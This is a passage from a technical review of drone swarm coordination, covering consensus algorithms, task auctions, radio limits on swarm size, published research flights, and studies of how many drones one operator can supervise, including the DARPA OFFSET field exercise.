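| Delay 1 s, position error 1.5 m | 11 m | 43 m |

A slow swarm is therefore limited mainly by how accurately the drones know their positions, and an enemy can reduce that accuracy by jamming or spoofing satellite navigation. Drones can avoid part of this problem by measuring the distance to each other directly, by camera or radio. This helps even if neither drone knows where it is on a map, because the error that matters is the error in the distance between them.

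Drones can fly closer together when they match speed and direction. At 10 m/s, if the one in front brakes hard and the one behind starts braking equally hard 0.2 s later, the gap shrinks by only 2 m. A gap of 5 m is therefore enough, allowing 3 m for position errors. For this reason, Reynolds described velocity matching as a predictive form of collision avoidance. The benefit disappears when a drone turns back to recharge or dives at a target, because it crosses the paths of the others.

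### Agreeing on a number

Flocking keeps drones together, but many tasks also require them to agree on something, such as an altitude, a heading or the position of a truck that several of them have seen. Engineers call this consensus. In the simplest method, each drone keeps its own estimate x and continuously moves it towards the estimates of the drones it can hear:

ẋᵢ = the sum over neighbours of (xⱼ − xᵢ)

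The dot means "rate of change". Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, write the rule for the whole group as

ẋ = −Lx

where L is a table of numbers, called the graph Laplacian, that records who hears whom. Each drone has one row. The row contains the number of neighbours the drone hears, in its own column, and −1 in the column of each of those neighbours. For four drones in a line, each hearing only the drones next to it,

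```
      1  -1   0   0
L =  -1   2  -1   0
      0  -1   2  -1
      0   0  -1   1
```

Suppose the four drones must choose a common search altitude and start with proposals of 40, 60, 70 and 110 m. Drone 1 hears only drone 2, whose proposal is 20 m higher, so it raises its own at 20 m per second. Drone 3 hears one proposal 10 m below its own and one 40 m above, so it moves up at 30 m per second. All four keep adjusting as new messages arrive:

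| Time | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 60 m | 70 m | 110 m |
| 1 s | 53 m | 62 m | 76 m | 88 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 66 m | 74 m | 80 m |
| 5 s | 68 m | 69 m | 71 m | 72 m |

The drones' estimates are converging on 70 m, the average of the four proposals, although no drone ever received all four. Whatever amount one drone adds to its estimate because of a neighbour, that neighbour subtracts from its own, so the total, and therefore the average, never changes.

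How quickly the drones agree depends on the eigenvalues of L, which are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement die away. For the line they are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41 per second. The zero belongs to complete agreement, which doesn't change. The next smallest, λ₂, limits how quickly the whole group agrees, because it belongs to the slowest pattern, in which one end of the line is high and the other is low. The largest, λ_max, belongs to a zigzag in which each drone disagrees sharply with its neighbours.

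### What late messages do

Fast correction becomes a problem when messages are late. Suppose each message arrives after a delay τ, and each drone compares it with its own estimate from the same earlier moment. A pattern of disagreement y with eigenvalue λ then follows

ẏ(t) = −λ y(t − τ)

If λτ = π/2, one solution is y = cos(λt), which swings back and forth forever. The correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it pushes the estimates past agreement each time. With a shorter delay the swings die out, and with a longer one they grow. The zigzag reaches this threshold first because it has the largest eigenvalue, so the group agrees only if

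τ < π / (2λ_max)

Olfati-Saber and Murray proved this limit in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). For the line of four drones, the limit is about 0.46 s. If 100 drones all listen to one another, λ_max is 100 and the limit falls to about 0.016 s. A later note, *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems*, corrects "a pretty serious mistake" in the 2007 survey, but the derivation above doesn't rely on that survey.

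The pattern of links matters more than the number of drones. For 100 drones:

| Who hears whom | Longest tolerable delay | Time to cut disagreement to 1%, without delay |
|---|---|---|
| A line, each hearing the drones next to it | 0.39 s | 78 minutes |
| A 10 × 10 grid, each hearing up to four others | 0.20 s | 47 s |
| A star, all exchanging messages with one hub | 0.016 s | 4.6 s |
| All hearing all | 0.016 s | 0.05 s |

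Olfati-Saber and colleagues conclude that networks should not be built around members with very many links. That is right for the star but too sweeping for a group in which every drone hears every other. Designers can turn down the gain, so that each drone responds less strongly to every message. With a gain of k, the limit on delay becomes π/(2kλ_max), as *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013) notes for electricity grids. At a gain of one-twentieth, both the star and the fully connected group tolerate a delay of 0.31 s, but the fully connected group still agrees in about a second, while the star takes a minute and a half. Full connection is still impractical for a large swarm because it demands too much of the radio channel.

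A few long-distance links can help a group agree much faster. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated networks that each had 100 members and 300 links. When some of the links ran to random distant members, the group agreed about 22 times faster than when all the links ran between near neighbours. Drones are less free to use long links, because these need a stronger transmitter or other drones to relay the message.

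The delay limit also depends on whether the rule uses a delayed value for a drone's own estimate. A real drone knows its own estimate immediately, and only its neighbours' estimates are late. But according to *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015), almost all work on delayed consensus assumes that both are late. If only the neighbours' estimates are late, the group can agree however long the delays are, provided they stay below some fixed bound and messages keep connecting the whole group often enough. *New Results on Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms* (2020) treats this as well known.

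The drawback is that the drones no longer settle on the plain average. In *Consensus in Multi-Agent Systems with Uniform and Nonuniform Communication Delays*, Naderi, Blondin and Roy (2026) derived the weighted average that they reach instead, and tested the method on wheeled robots that communicated over Wi-Fi. Drones with more neighbours or longer message delays have more weight in this average. With a half-second delay on every link, the four drones in the example would settle on 69.3 m instead of 70 m. That difference is too small to matter for an altitude, but a similar error could matter if the drones were combining careful measurements and needed the true average. Naderi and colleagues still assume that the delay on each link is constant, but it won't be for radio links in a forest or under jamming.

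### Lost links and dishonest members

Losing a message now and then does little harm. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe proofs that members still agree when links come and go, as long as the links that appear over each stretch of time, taken together, connect everyone. But a permanent failure can prevent agreement. If drones 2 and 3 lose their link for good, one pair settles on 50 m and the other on 90 m. The drones within each pair agree exactly, and neither pair can tell from its own numbers that the other has settled on a different value.

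A drone that keeps sending bad data is harder to deal with. Suppose drone 4's computer freezes and keeps broadcasting 110 m. The other three will all move to 110 m, because they keep adjusting and drone 4 doesn't. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that a single member that never changes its value prevents the group from computing the average. If drone 1 is also stuck, at 40 m, the two healthy drones between them settle at about 63 m and 87 m, and the group never agrees. An enemy who captures a drone or imitates its messages could cause the same failures on purpose.

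Encryption helps keep out impostors, but not a faulty drone that holds the right key. As a further defence, each drone can discard the highest and lowest values it receives and average the rest. This requires enough neighbours sending correct values. In a line, each drone has at most two neighbours, so discarding the highest and lowest values would leave nothing to average.

### Sharing out tasks by auction

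Drones that can agree on one number still need a way to divide up tasks, and a common one is an auction. Each drone calculates how well it could do each task and broadcasts that score as a bid. Every drone remembers the highest bid it has heard for each task and passes it on, so no auctioneer is needed. In a line of four drones, the winning bid reaches everyone after at most three rounds of messages.

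Suppose two drones must watch a bridge and a barn, one each. The score is how many minutes a drone could spend watching before it has to fly home:

| | Bridge | Barn |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 min | 9 min |
| Drone B | 9 min | 1 min |

In the simplest auction, the highest bid wins and the remaining drones bid for what is left. Drone A wins the bridge with a bid of 10 minutes, so drone B gets the barn, which it can watch for only 1 minute. They watch for 11 minutes in total, but the total would be 18 if they swapped places.

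This kind of auction always achieves at least half of the best possible total score, provided no score is negative. Each winning bid rules out at most two pairings in the best plan, the one that used the same drone and the one that used the same task. Neither could have scored higher than the winning bid, or the auction would have picked it first, so the best total is at most twice what the auction achieves. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) extended this guarantee to drones that each take on a list of tasks.

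For lists of tasks, the guarantee holds only if assigning one task never makes another more valuable. This condition is met when drones search two overlapping fields, but not when one drone must mark a target for another to attack, because each of those tasks is worthless without the other.

An auction with prices gives a better result. A drone can take a task from another by raising the task's price, and each drone chooses the task with the highest score after subtracting the price. Drone A first raises the bridge's price by about 1, because it values the bridge only 1 minute more than the barn. Drone B values the bridge 8 minutes more, so it outbids drone A, which moves to the barn. The total is now 18. The mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas introduced this method in 1979. Its result falls short of the best possible by at most the number of drones times the smallest permitted raise. Smaller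 raises give better results but can take many more messages.

Both guarantees assume that the bids are accurate and that they reach every drone. A faulty drone that bids 1,000 for every task can win them and do nothing. If a hill blocks messages between two halves of the group, each half may send a drone to the bridge. An auction also takes its list of tasks as given, so if the list includes a false target, it will still assign a drone to attack it.

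For some tasks, drones don't need individual assignments. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the desired formation as a map of how densely drones should fill each part of the sky. If a drone drops out, nearby drones spread into the gap. Formations that give each drone a numbered place usually need a central computer to reassign the places whenever a drone joins or leaves.

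### Why radio limits the size of a swarm

All these methods need messages, and drones on the same radio channel have to share it. Suppose one message takes half a millisecond to send. If 100 drones can all hear one another, they must take turns, so one round takes 50 milliseconds. That is about three times the 16-millisecond limit for 100 fully connected drones at unit gain. With 1,000 drones, a round takes half a second, so each drone can send only a tenth as often.

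Lower transmission power lets distant drones transmit at the same time, but a message to the other side of the swarm then needs other drones to relay it. In a square grid of n drones, crossing the swarm takes roughly √n hops, so a swarm four times as large needs twice as many. As the swarm grows, drones spend a larger share of their transmission time relaying other drones' messages.

Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, showed that in their model of a radio network whose members send to distant partners, the data rate available to each member falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, even with the best placement and scheduling. With random placement it falls slightly faster, as 1/√(n log n). Growing from 25 drones to 100 cuts each drone's share by half with the best placement and by nearly 60% with random placement. Better radios raise the rate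 for everyone, but each drone's share still shrinks as the group grows.

The fall comes from sending messages across the whole group, and drones can avoid it by exchanging messages only with their neighbours. If 20 drones are within interference range of one another, a round takes 10 milliseconds whether the swarm has 100 members or 10,000, as long as new drones widen the swarm rather than make it denser. Short links are also harder to jam, because in open air a signal from a tenth of the distance arrives 100 times stronger. It also helps to send less data. Machado and colleagues' drones each need to share only one number, their progress along the path, with their two nearest neighbours.

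Information then spreads slowly, as in the line of 100, where it took 78 minutes. A designer can let urgent messages, such as an order to stop, reach the whole group and keep everything else local. But sending video from every drone to one operator doesn't scale, so a large swarm has to process images on board and send only what it has found.

### Central or decentralised control

With central control, one computer receives every drone's position, makes a plan and sends each drone its orders. It can choose the 18-minute plan at once, with no bidding. A laptop can find the best way to match 100 drones to 100 tasks in well under a second, so computing power is rarely a reason to decentralise small groups. A central system is also easier to test, because engineers can examine one plan instead of predicting what many interacting drones will do.

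Central control breaks down when drones lose their link to the computer. Suppose ten drones are searching a valley and a ridge blocks the signal to three of them. Those three can't receive new orders, even if they can still exchange messages with one another. If the enemy jams or destroys the ground station, all ten lose coordination at once. The computer could fly on one of the drones, which shortens the links, but the others then need a way to replace it if it crashes.

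Under decentralised control, the three drones behind the ridge can continue to divide the work among themselves. They may also search ground that the other seven have already covered, since neither group knows what the other is doing. Decentralisation protects against the loss of individual drones, but not against a mistake that all of them share, such as a software fault that makes all ten fail in the same way.

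A decentralised group is also harder to stop. In a centrally controlled group, the operator can have the computer withdraw the orders of every drone still linked to it. Drones in a decentralised group may keep coordinating with one another even after they lose their link to the operator.

The methods a drone can run on board also have weaknesses, which Zhang and colleagues describe while proposing an alternative. Simple flocking rules need little computing but adapt poorly to conditions their designers didn't foresee. Methods that calculate the best path several seconds ahead need accurate models of the drone and much more computing. Drones can also learn their behaviour from simulated flights, but nobody can guarantee what they will do in a situation unlike their training.

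A sensible design divides decisions by how quickly they are needed. Two drones that are 27 m apart and closing at 20 m/s can't wait for a ground station, so each should avoid collisions by itself. Choosing which valley to search next can wait several seconds, and a central computer will usually choose better if its link to the drones is working. Many systems can therefore be partly central and partly decentralised. Machado and colleagues designed their method for drones that decide for themselves, but hardware constraints led them to run all the calculations on one ground computer when they tested it in flight.

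## Research flights: what swarms have done in laboratories and outdoors

Most methods for coordinating a swarm have never been tested outdoors. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) reviewed 330 papers on swarm control from five years of engineering conferences. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1%, about three papers, included an outdoor flight with more than three drones.

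Indoor laboratories remove two of the hardest problems, which are finding each drone's position and communicating by radio. Cameras around the room track each drone and supply its position. This technique, called motion capture, is far more precise than ordinary satellite positioning. The radios work over only a few metres, with little interference. To judge what a flight shows about a swarm, readers need to know where the drones got their positions and which computer planned their paths.

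### From ten drones to thirty, and into the forest

In 2014 a group at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest flew ten quadcopters outdoors with no central computer. Earlier experiments of this kind had used three or four drones. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes how the group fitted commercial drones with its own autopilot boards. The drones used satellite positioning to flock, hold formations and follow a target.

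Four years later the group flew 30 drones. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, called this the largest outdoor swarm yet to flock and avoid collisions without central control. The drones flew at 8 m/s in a confined space. The flocking rules are hard to tune by hand at that speed because each rule has several numerical settings, and changing one setting affects how well the others work. The group instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which simulates flights with many different settings, keeps the settings that score best, alters them slightly and repeats the process. ELTE's *Chattering drone swarms, synchronized flight* also mentions a thousand drones, which flew only in simulation.

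Zhou and colleagues flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest using onboard sensors instead of satellite positioning (*Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild*, 2022).

Later forest flights used fewer drones but set them harder tasks. In *PACNav* (2023), four drones crossed a natural forest without radio messages or outside positioning, and only one knew the destination. The others each watched their neighbours and chose one to follow. As more of them chose the informed drone, the group headed more directly for the destination and reached it after 300 seconds. In *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025), four drones with laser scanners followed a fifth through dense forest at up to 3 m/s. They spread out around it so that trees would not block their view, and none collided.

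*Hierarchical Trajectory (Re)Planning for a Large Scale Swarm* (2025) reports an indoor flight of 24 Crazyflies, quadcopters that weigh about 27 g each. They started in an ellipse and crossed to the opposite side of a room that contained a ladder, a bicycle and two chairs. The drones were too small to plan their own paths, so one computer planned the paths for all of them.

A paper's title can be misleading about what its flights tested. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026) describes an experiment with four Crazyflies in a motion-capture room. The drones couldn't carry distance sensors, so the researchers took the distances from the motion-capture system and added random errors. They also assumed that each drone could see in every direction with nothing in the way. The flights therefore tested what the drones do with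 such measurements, but not whether they could obtain them.

### Checking for collisions before they happen

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a safety method from simulation would work on cheap drones in a field. In this method, called reachability analysis, each drone calculates every position it could reach in the next few seconds and broadcasts a box containing those positions. Any drone that receives the box compares it with its own. If the boxes overlap, the receiving drone brakes and hovers. If they don't, the two drones can't collide during that time, provided the errors in their position and speed estimates are no larger than assumed.

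Suppose a drone is flying east at 10 m/s, its reported position is accurate to within 1.5 m, and its box covers the next 4 seconds of flight. The box runs from 1.5 m behind the reported position to 41.5 m in front. Allowing for errors in the drone's speed would make the box longer. If a second drone approaches head-on at the same speed, the boxes first overlap when the drones are 83 m apart, about 4 seconds before they would meet.

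Overlapping boxes don't always mean danger. Each box covers the whole 4 seconds, so two drones can trigger an alarm even if one will cross the other's path well before the other arrives. To limit false alarms, each drone tries to shrink its box. It first treats the 4 seconds as a single step, which is quick to calculate but makes the box too large. It then repeats the calculation with two steps of 2 seconds, then four of 1 second, and so on until its computing time runs out. In one example, two drones raised a false alarm with 1 millisecond of computing time but not with 50 milliseconds.

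The test used eight quadcopters, each with a satellite receiver, a low-power radio and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The drones followed a target on the ground, all flying at the same altitude. To imitate a serious fault in the swarm's controller, the ground station then ordered every drone to fly to the same point. The drones avoided every collision and detected the danger 3.2 seconds in advance on average. A drone braking at 5 m/s² would take 2 seconds to stop from the top speed of 10 m/s.

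Phillips and colleagues report 140 forced collisions, but they also give 140 as the total number of vehicle flights, and elsewhere as the number of flights within the six swarm deployments. Six flights of eight drones make only 48 vehicle flights, so the number of separate tests is unclear. Even 140 independent tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 2%, and repeated tests during the same few flights are weaker evidence than independent ones.

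The more useful result is the list of assumptions that failed outdoors:

- **Messages get through.** Each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Since every drone sends a new box each half-second, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But this holds only if the losses are independent, and a hill or a jammer could block all five.
- **Messages arrive promptly.** The average delay was 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. The longest was just under 1 second in the first round of tests and 2.8 seconds in the second.
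- **The computer keeps to its schedule.** The box calculation had a limit of 5 milliseconds but took up to 16, because the program would start another round whenever any time was left. After the researchers made it predict whether the next round would finish, the longest calculation took 5.3 milliseconds.
- **Identical drones perform identically.** In the first round of tests, two of the eight had much longer worst-case message delays than the rest, and the researchers did not investigate why.

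Their simulator had not included message delays or losses, so it could not have revealed the first two problems.

The delays also affect how often the drones must broadcast. Phillips and colleagues wanted five messages to fit into the time before a collision. Their formula for the longest permissible interval between messages adds the delay to the 4-second look-ahead and divides by four, the number of intervals between five messages. Adding the delay appears to be a sign error, because a delay leaves less time. With a half-second delay, subtracting it gives 0.875 seconds instead of 1.125. The flights used a half-second interval, which satisfies both versions. But at that interval, if every message took 2.8 seconds to arrive, only three could arrive before the collision. The chance that at least one got through would be 94%, and even the first would leave barely more than a second to brake.

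As such a swarm grew, its radio network would become overloaded long before computing power ran out. Phillips and colleagues calculate that a Raspberry Pi could handle almost 4,000 drones, though their formula gives about 630 with the slower times they measured in the second round.

### Loose flocks, aligned flocks and an intruder

A small change in a flocking rule can change how the whole group moves. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues studied this with ten 500 g quadcopters near Bordeaux (*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, 2025). Each drone responded only to the two neighbours that influenced it most. The researchers could adjust the strength of cohesion and alignment separately.

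With weak alignment, the drones stayed together but flew in different directions, like a cloud of midges. With strong alignment they moved like a school of fish. The researchers measured the difference by polarisation:

P = |e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N| / N

Here N is the number of drones and each e is an arrow of length 1 pointing the way one drone is flying. If ten drones all fly north, P is 1. If eight fly north and two fly south, P is 0.6. If all ten fly in random directions, P averages about 0.28.

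Outdoors, the swarm changed from a loose flock to an aligned one at alignment settings between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute most of this gap to their simplified model of how the drones move. In simulation, a swarm of 20 also needed a setting about twice as high as a swarm of ten to become aligned. A swarm that gains or loses many drones may therefore behave differently at the same settings.

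When the researchers switched from weak to strong alignment, the flock lined up in about 5 seconds. After they switched back, the flock took about 15 seconds to fall out of line, probably because strong alignment forces drones into the same direction, but weak alignment doesn't force them into different ones.

The researchers also sent an eleventh drone towards the middle of the flock. The others turned or moved apart to let it pass and lined up again within 5 to 6 seconds. In simulation, with 200 runs for each condition, flocks near the transition recovered faster than strongly aligned ones. The field data come from two days of flying and are much noisier.

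The intruder was a poor stand-in for a real threat. It flew in straight lines, and the avoidance rule needed to know its position. Verdoucq and colleagues describe no onboard sensor for finding that position, and an enemy drone would not report it.

The drones also depended heavily on ground equipment. A reference station corrected their satellite positions to within about 10 cm. Each drone had its own control program, but the flight system came from a drone-show company and accepted commands only through the company's ground station. The experiment therefore tested decentralised rules, but losing that ground station would have stopped the coordination.

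### Measuring distances by radio

Drones can also work out where they are by measuring the distances between them. In *Decentralized and Fully Onboard*, Goudar and Schoellig (2026) gave each of three drones a camera, motion sensors and an ultra-wideband radio, which can measure the distance to another radio to within about 10 cm.

A drone needs both its camera and its radio to work out where its neighbours are. It can use the camera and motion sensors to estimate how far it has moved, but small errors build up. The radio measures the distance to a neighbour without this build-up, but doesn't give the direction. Suppose a neighbour at the same height is hovering 5 m away. The drone flies 3 m east, and the distance falls to 4 m. The neighbour must now be directly north or south of the drone, since only those positions fit both distances. If the drone then moves north and the distance shrinks,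 the neighbour is to the north.

In Goudar and Schoellig's system, each drone estimates its position from its own movement, the measured distances and its neighbours' latest estimates of their positions. It gives less weight to a neighbour whose position is uncertain. The drones don't have to synchronise their calculations. A drone applies a late measurement to the moment it was taken, and if a neighbour's reply gets lost, it leaves that measurement out.

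The drones kept formation in all 22 flights, which took place in an indoor arena, inside a metal dome without satellite reception, and outdoors under trees in some wind. When the leader flew in a circle indoors, the two followers estimated their positions to within about 10 cm. Errors in the spacing between drones averaged 10 to 22 cm.

In the measured tests, the leader relied on motion capture for its own position. The drones flew no faster than 0.4 m/s in the straight-line tests, well below walking pace. Goudar and Schoellig provide video of the flights at the dome and the trees, but no measured errors. The drones had no way to avoid obstacles.

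In a larger group, each pair of drones would measure its distance less often, because only one pair can use the ranging radio at a time. The team made 12 measurements a second, or four for each of the three pairs. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at the same rate each pair would get a measurement about every 4 seconds. The method also allows drones to measure distances only to their nearest neighbours, which would make each pair's measurements more frequent.

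### Planning onboard, with positions from the room

Toumieh, Mistry and colleagues (2026) built a faster swarm but flew it only in a motion-capture room. *SwarmNxt* describes 660 g quadcopters that cost about 2,300 Swiss francs each and carry a powerful computer. Each drone plans its own path and broadcasts it so that the others can plan around it.

In a space 8 m square and 4 m high, six drones swapped places across a circle and then flew between random points. They reached 5 m/s and flew for about two hours in total without a collision. In the detailed measurements, the centres of the drones, which are 27 cm across, stayed at least 0.65 m apart. Four drones then flew among fixed obstacles, which they detected with their cameras, for a total of 30 minutes without a collision.

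Toumieh and colleagues call only the planning decentralised. Every position still passed from the motion-capture system through one host computer. They kept this arrangement because they considered the existing ways for a group of drones to locate itself by camera too slow and inaccurate for fast swarm flight. Their drones also had little computing power left for such methods, because detecting obstacles took up 95% of the graphics processor.

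SwarmNxt's drones lost 0.2% of their messages, compared with 40% in the Nebraska team's field tests (Phillips and colleagues), and the average delay with six drones was 9 milliseconds instead of several hundred. Some of the difference comes from the equipment. The Nebraska team considered stronger radios but rejected them because their power use would have severely shortened the flights.

### How group size relates to outside positioning

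The table groups the flights by how the drones found their positions:

| Study | Drones | Place | Source of position | Where planning ran | Obstacles | Flight time | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Trajectory (Re)Planning for a Large Scale Swarm* | 24 | Indoors | Motion capture | Central computer | Ladder, bicycle, chairs | Not given | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues, indoors | 15 | Indoors | Motion capture | Probably off the drones | None | Not given | None |
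| Toumieh and colleagues, open space | 6 | Indoors | Motion capture | Onboard | None | 2 hours in total | No collisions; some control calculations late |
| Toumieh and colleagues, obstacles | 4 | Indoors | Motion capture | Onboard | Fixed obstacles | 30 minutes in total | No collisions; some control calculations late |
| Vásárhelyi and colleagues | 30 | Outdoors | Satellite | Onboard | Yes | Not given | No collisions |
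| Verdoucq and colleagues | 10 | Outdoors | Corrected satellite | Through a ground station | One intruding drone | 15–20 minutes per run | None; noisy data |
| Phillips and colleagues | 8 | Outdoors | Satellite | Onboard collision checks | None | Not given | No collisions; 40% of messages lost |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 | Bamboo forest | Onboard sensors | Onboard | Trees | Not given | Not given |
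| *PACNav* | 4 | Forest | Onboard sensors | Onboard | Trees | 5 minutes | None |
| *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* | 4 | Forest | Onboard laser scanners | Onboard | Trees | Not given | No collisions |
| Zhang and colleagues, outdoors | 4 | Outdoors | Onboard laser scanners | Onboard | Gate, moving drones | Not given | No collisions; uneven spacing |
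| Goudar and Schoellig | 3 | Indoors, dome, under trees | Onboard; motion capture for the leader in measured tests | Onboard | None | 22 flights | None |

Groups that received their positions from an external source had up to 30 drones, while those that found their own had three to ten. *tinySLAM-based exploration with a swarm of nano-UAVs* (2023) cites a survey that similarly found that the largest swarms with distributed control and only onboard sensing had fewer than ten drones. Zhou and colleagues' group of ten is slightly larger than that, and the later groups in the table that found their own positions had three or four.

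Zhang and colleagues tested the same formation method indoors and outdoors. Indoors, 15 Crazyflies formed the letter A. When four landed on command, the other 11 spread out to fill the gaps. Outdoors, the team flew only four drones, which carried laser scanners and onboard computers. The four passed through a 5 m gate while other drones flew back and forth on both sides of it. Each could compare only 2,000 possible manoeuvres at a time, against 10,000 in simulation. There were no collisions, but the spacing became less regular near the gate.

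Satellite positioning gives all the drones coordinates on the same map, and its errors don't build up during the flight. Drones that rely only on onboard sensors must work out how their separate position estimates fit together. They also need heavier sensors and computers, which shorten their flights.

Still, a dozen experiments can't show how strong the trade-off is. Larger drones with better sensors cost more, so budgets may explain part of the pattern. Practical problems also kept some swarms small. Toumieh and colleagues, for example, flew only four drones among obstacles because the cameras on the others weren't fully calibrated. The experiments don't establish an upper limit on what is possible.

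### What the flights did not test

None of these experiments kept a swarm in the air for hours. Verdoucq and colleagues' runs lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the two hours reported for SwarmNxt are a cumulative total. No team reports testing the battery rotation that a swarm of small drones would need to watch an area all day.

The weather was also mild. None of the studies reports flying in rain, snow or icing conditions, though Verdoucq and colleagues flew in winds of about 20 km/h with gusts of 33 km/h, which is a useful test for a 500 g drone.

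No team jammed its drones' radios or spoofed their satellite signals. The 40% message loss in Phillips and colleagues' tests occurred without jamming, and a jammer could cause longer gaps in communication. The drones in *PACNav* avoid message loss because they don't exchange messages, but they have to see one another, which is harder in smoke or darkness.

False data from inside the swarm also went untested. In Phillips and colleagues' experiment, the ground station sent a dangerous order, but every drone still broadcast an accurate estimate of where it could go. If one drone broadcast a false box covering the whole field, every drone that received it would brake and hover until the ground station gave the all-clear. Spoofing that shifted only some drones' positions could instead let two drones collide while their boxes appeared to be far apart. If it shifted every drone's position by the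 same amount, the collision check would still work, because it depends only on relative positions.

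## Studies of operators: how many drones one person can supervise

One person can direct about a hundred robots, some of them simulated, if software does the flying and assigns tasks to each robot. The best evidence is a 2021 field study that measured the commander's workload. Researchers know much less about whether one person can also judge what that many drones find.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise before some have to wait for attention. The usual formula is

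fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without help. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to attend to it, including time spent working out what is going on. If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can supervise, is (60 + 10) / 10 = 7. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to six others.

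Olsen and Wood tested the idea with people who assigned search goals to simulated robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns, though Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, gives more recent timings. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interventions were take-offs after charging, which took 5 seconds. The others were new routes, which took 51 seconds, or manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite positioning, which took 38 seconds. These timings imply a fan-out of 9 to 12 drones per person.

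The formula leaves the operator no slack. With seven drones in the first example, the operator is busy every second, and nobody waits only if the drones need help strictly in turn. If the times vary at random around the same averages, a drone that needs help will find the operator busy about three times out of four. Queueing theory gives the average wait, assuming that both times follow an exponential distribution:

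| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 5 s |
| 7 | 82% | 16 s |
| 10 | 96% | 35 s |

A 16-second wait is harmless for a drone hovering over a field but dangerous for one drifting towards a power line. Some problems affect every drone at once. If jamming cuts off satellite positioning and each of ten drones then needs 38 seconds of manual control, the last one waits almost six minutes.

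A low average workload can be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person looking after ten robots that practise handling objects would be busy only 9% to 31% of the time, but it warns that these averages don't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long they could go unanswered.

### Commanding a group as one object

One person can supervise more drones by giving orders to whole groups. An operator who tells ten drones to search a building, and lets software divide up the walls, gives one order instead of ten. If each group needs attention as rarely as a single drone did in the first example, the operator can handle seven groups, or 70 drones.

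The number of faults still grows with the number of drones. Suppose each of 100 drones has one problem an hour that its software can't solve. If the operator spends 10 seconds on each problem, they take up about 17 minutes of every hour. At 30 seconds each, they take up 50 minutes, which leaves little time for the mission. Operators also need a way to control a single drone within a group. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which people did better when they could control both the overall goal and individual robots.

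### The OFFSET field study

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested group command with real robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of one team's swarm commanders during the final exercise, at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021 (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023). The robots were small drones and wheeled ground vehicles that cost roughly $750 to $3,900 each.

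The commander worked in a cinder-block building, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. At the start of a shift, the commander loaded a mission plan that the team had prepared and released it in stages. The first stage might send drones to inspect the outside of every building. The commander then gave further orders based on what the drones found, such as to search a particular building or return to base. Software could choose nearby robots with suitable cameras, and each robot planned its own route. If a robot stayed blocked for too long, the commander could nudge it or give it a new destination.

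A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these measurements into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Neural networks estimated the mental, physical, hearing and speaking load separately. Adams and colleagues had trained these networks on people supervising a single simulated aircraft.

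| Period | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 recorded shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with visitors watching | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, early afternoon, with radio failures | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon, two commanders, one measured | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

Adams and colleagues put the overall share of overload at 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of all 12,181. Either way, it comes to about half an hour in 17 hours.

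The overload had little to do with the number of robots. The full shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5%, took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day, with only 26 simulated robots. The longest unbroken spell of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander struggled to get orders through to simulated robots. One commander said of a time when position reports were at least half a minute late, "We were flying blind." Both commanders said that choosing individual robots by hand added to their workload. One commander once had to pick simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

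Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers the study's question with "Absolutely". The study supports a more modest claim, for several reasons:

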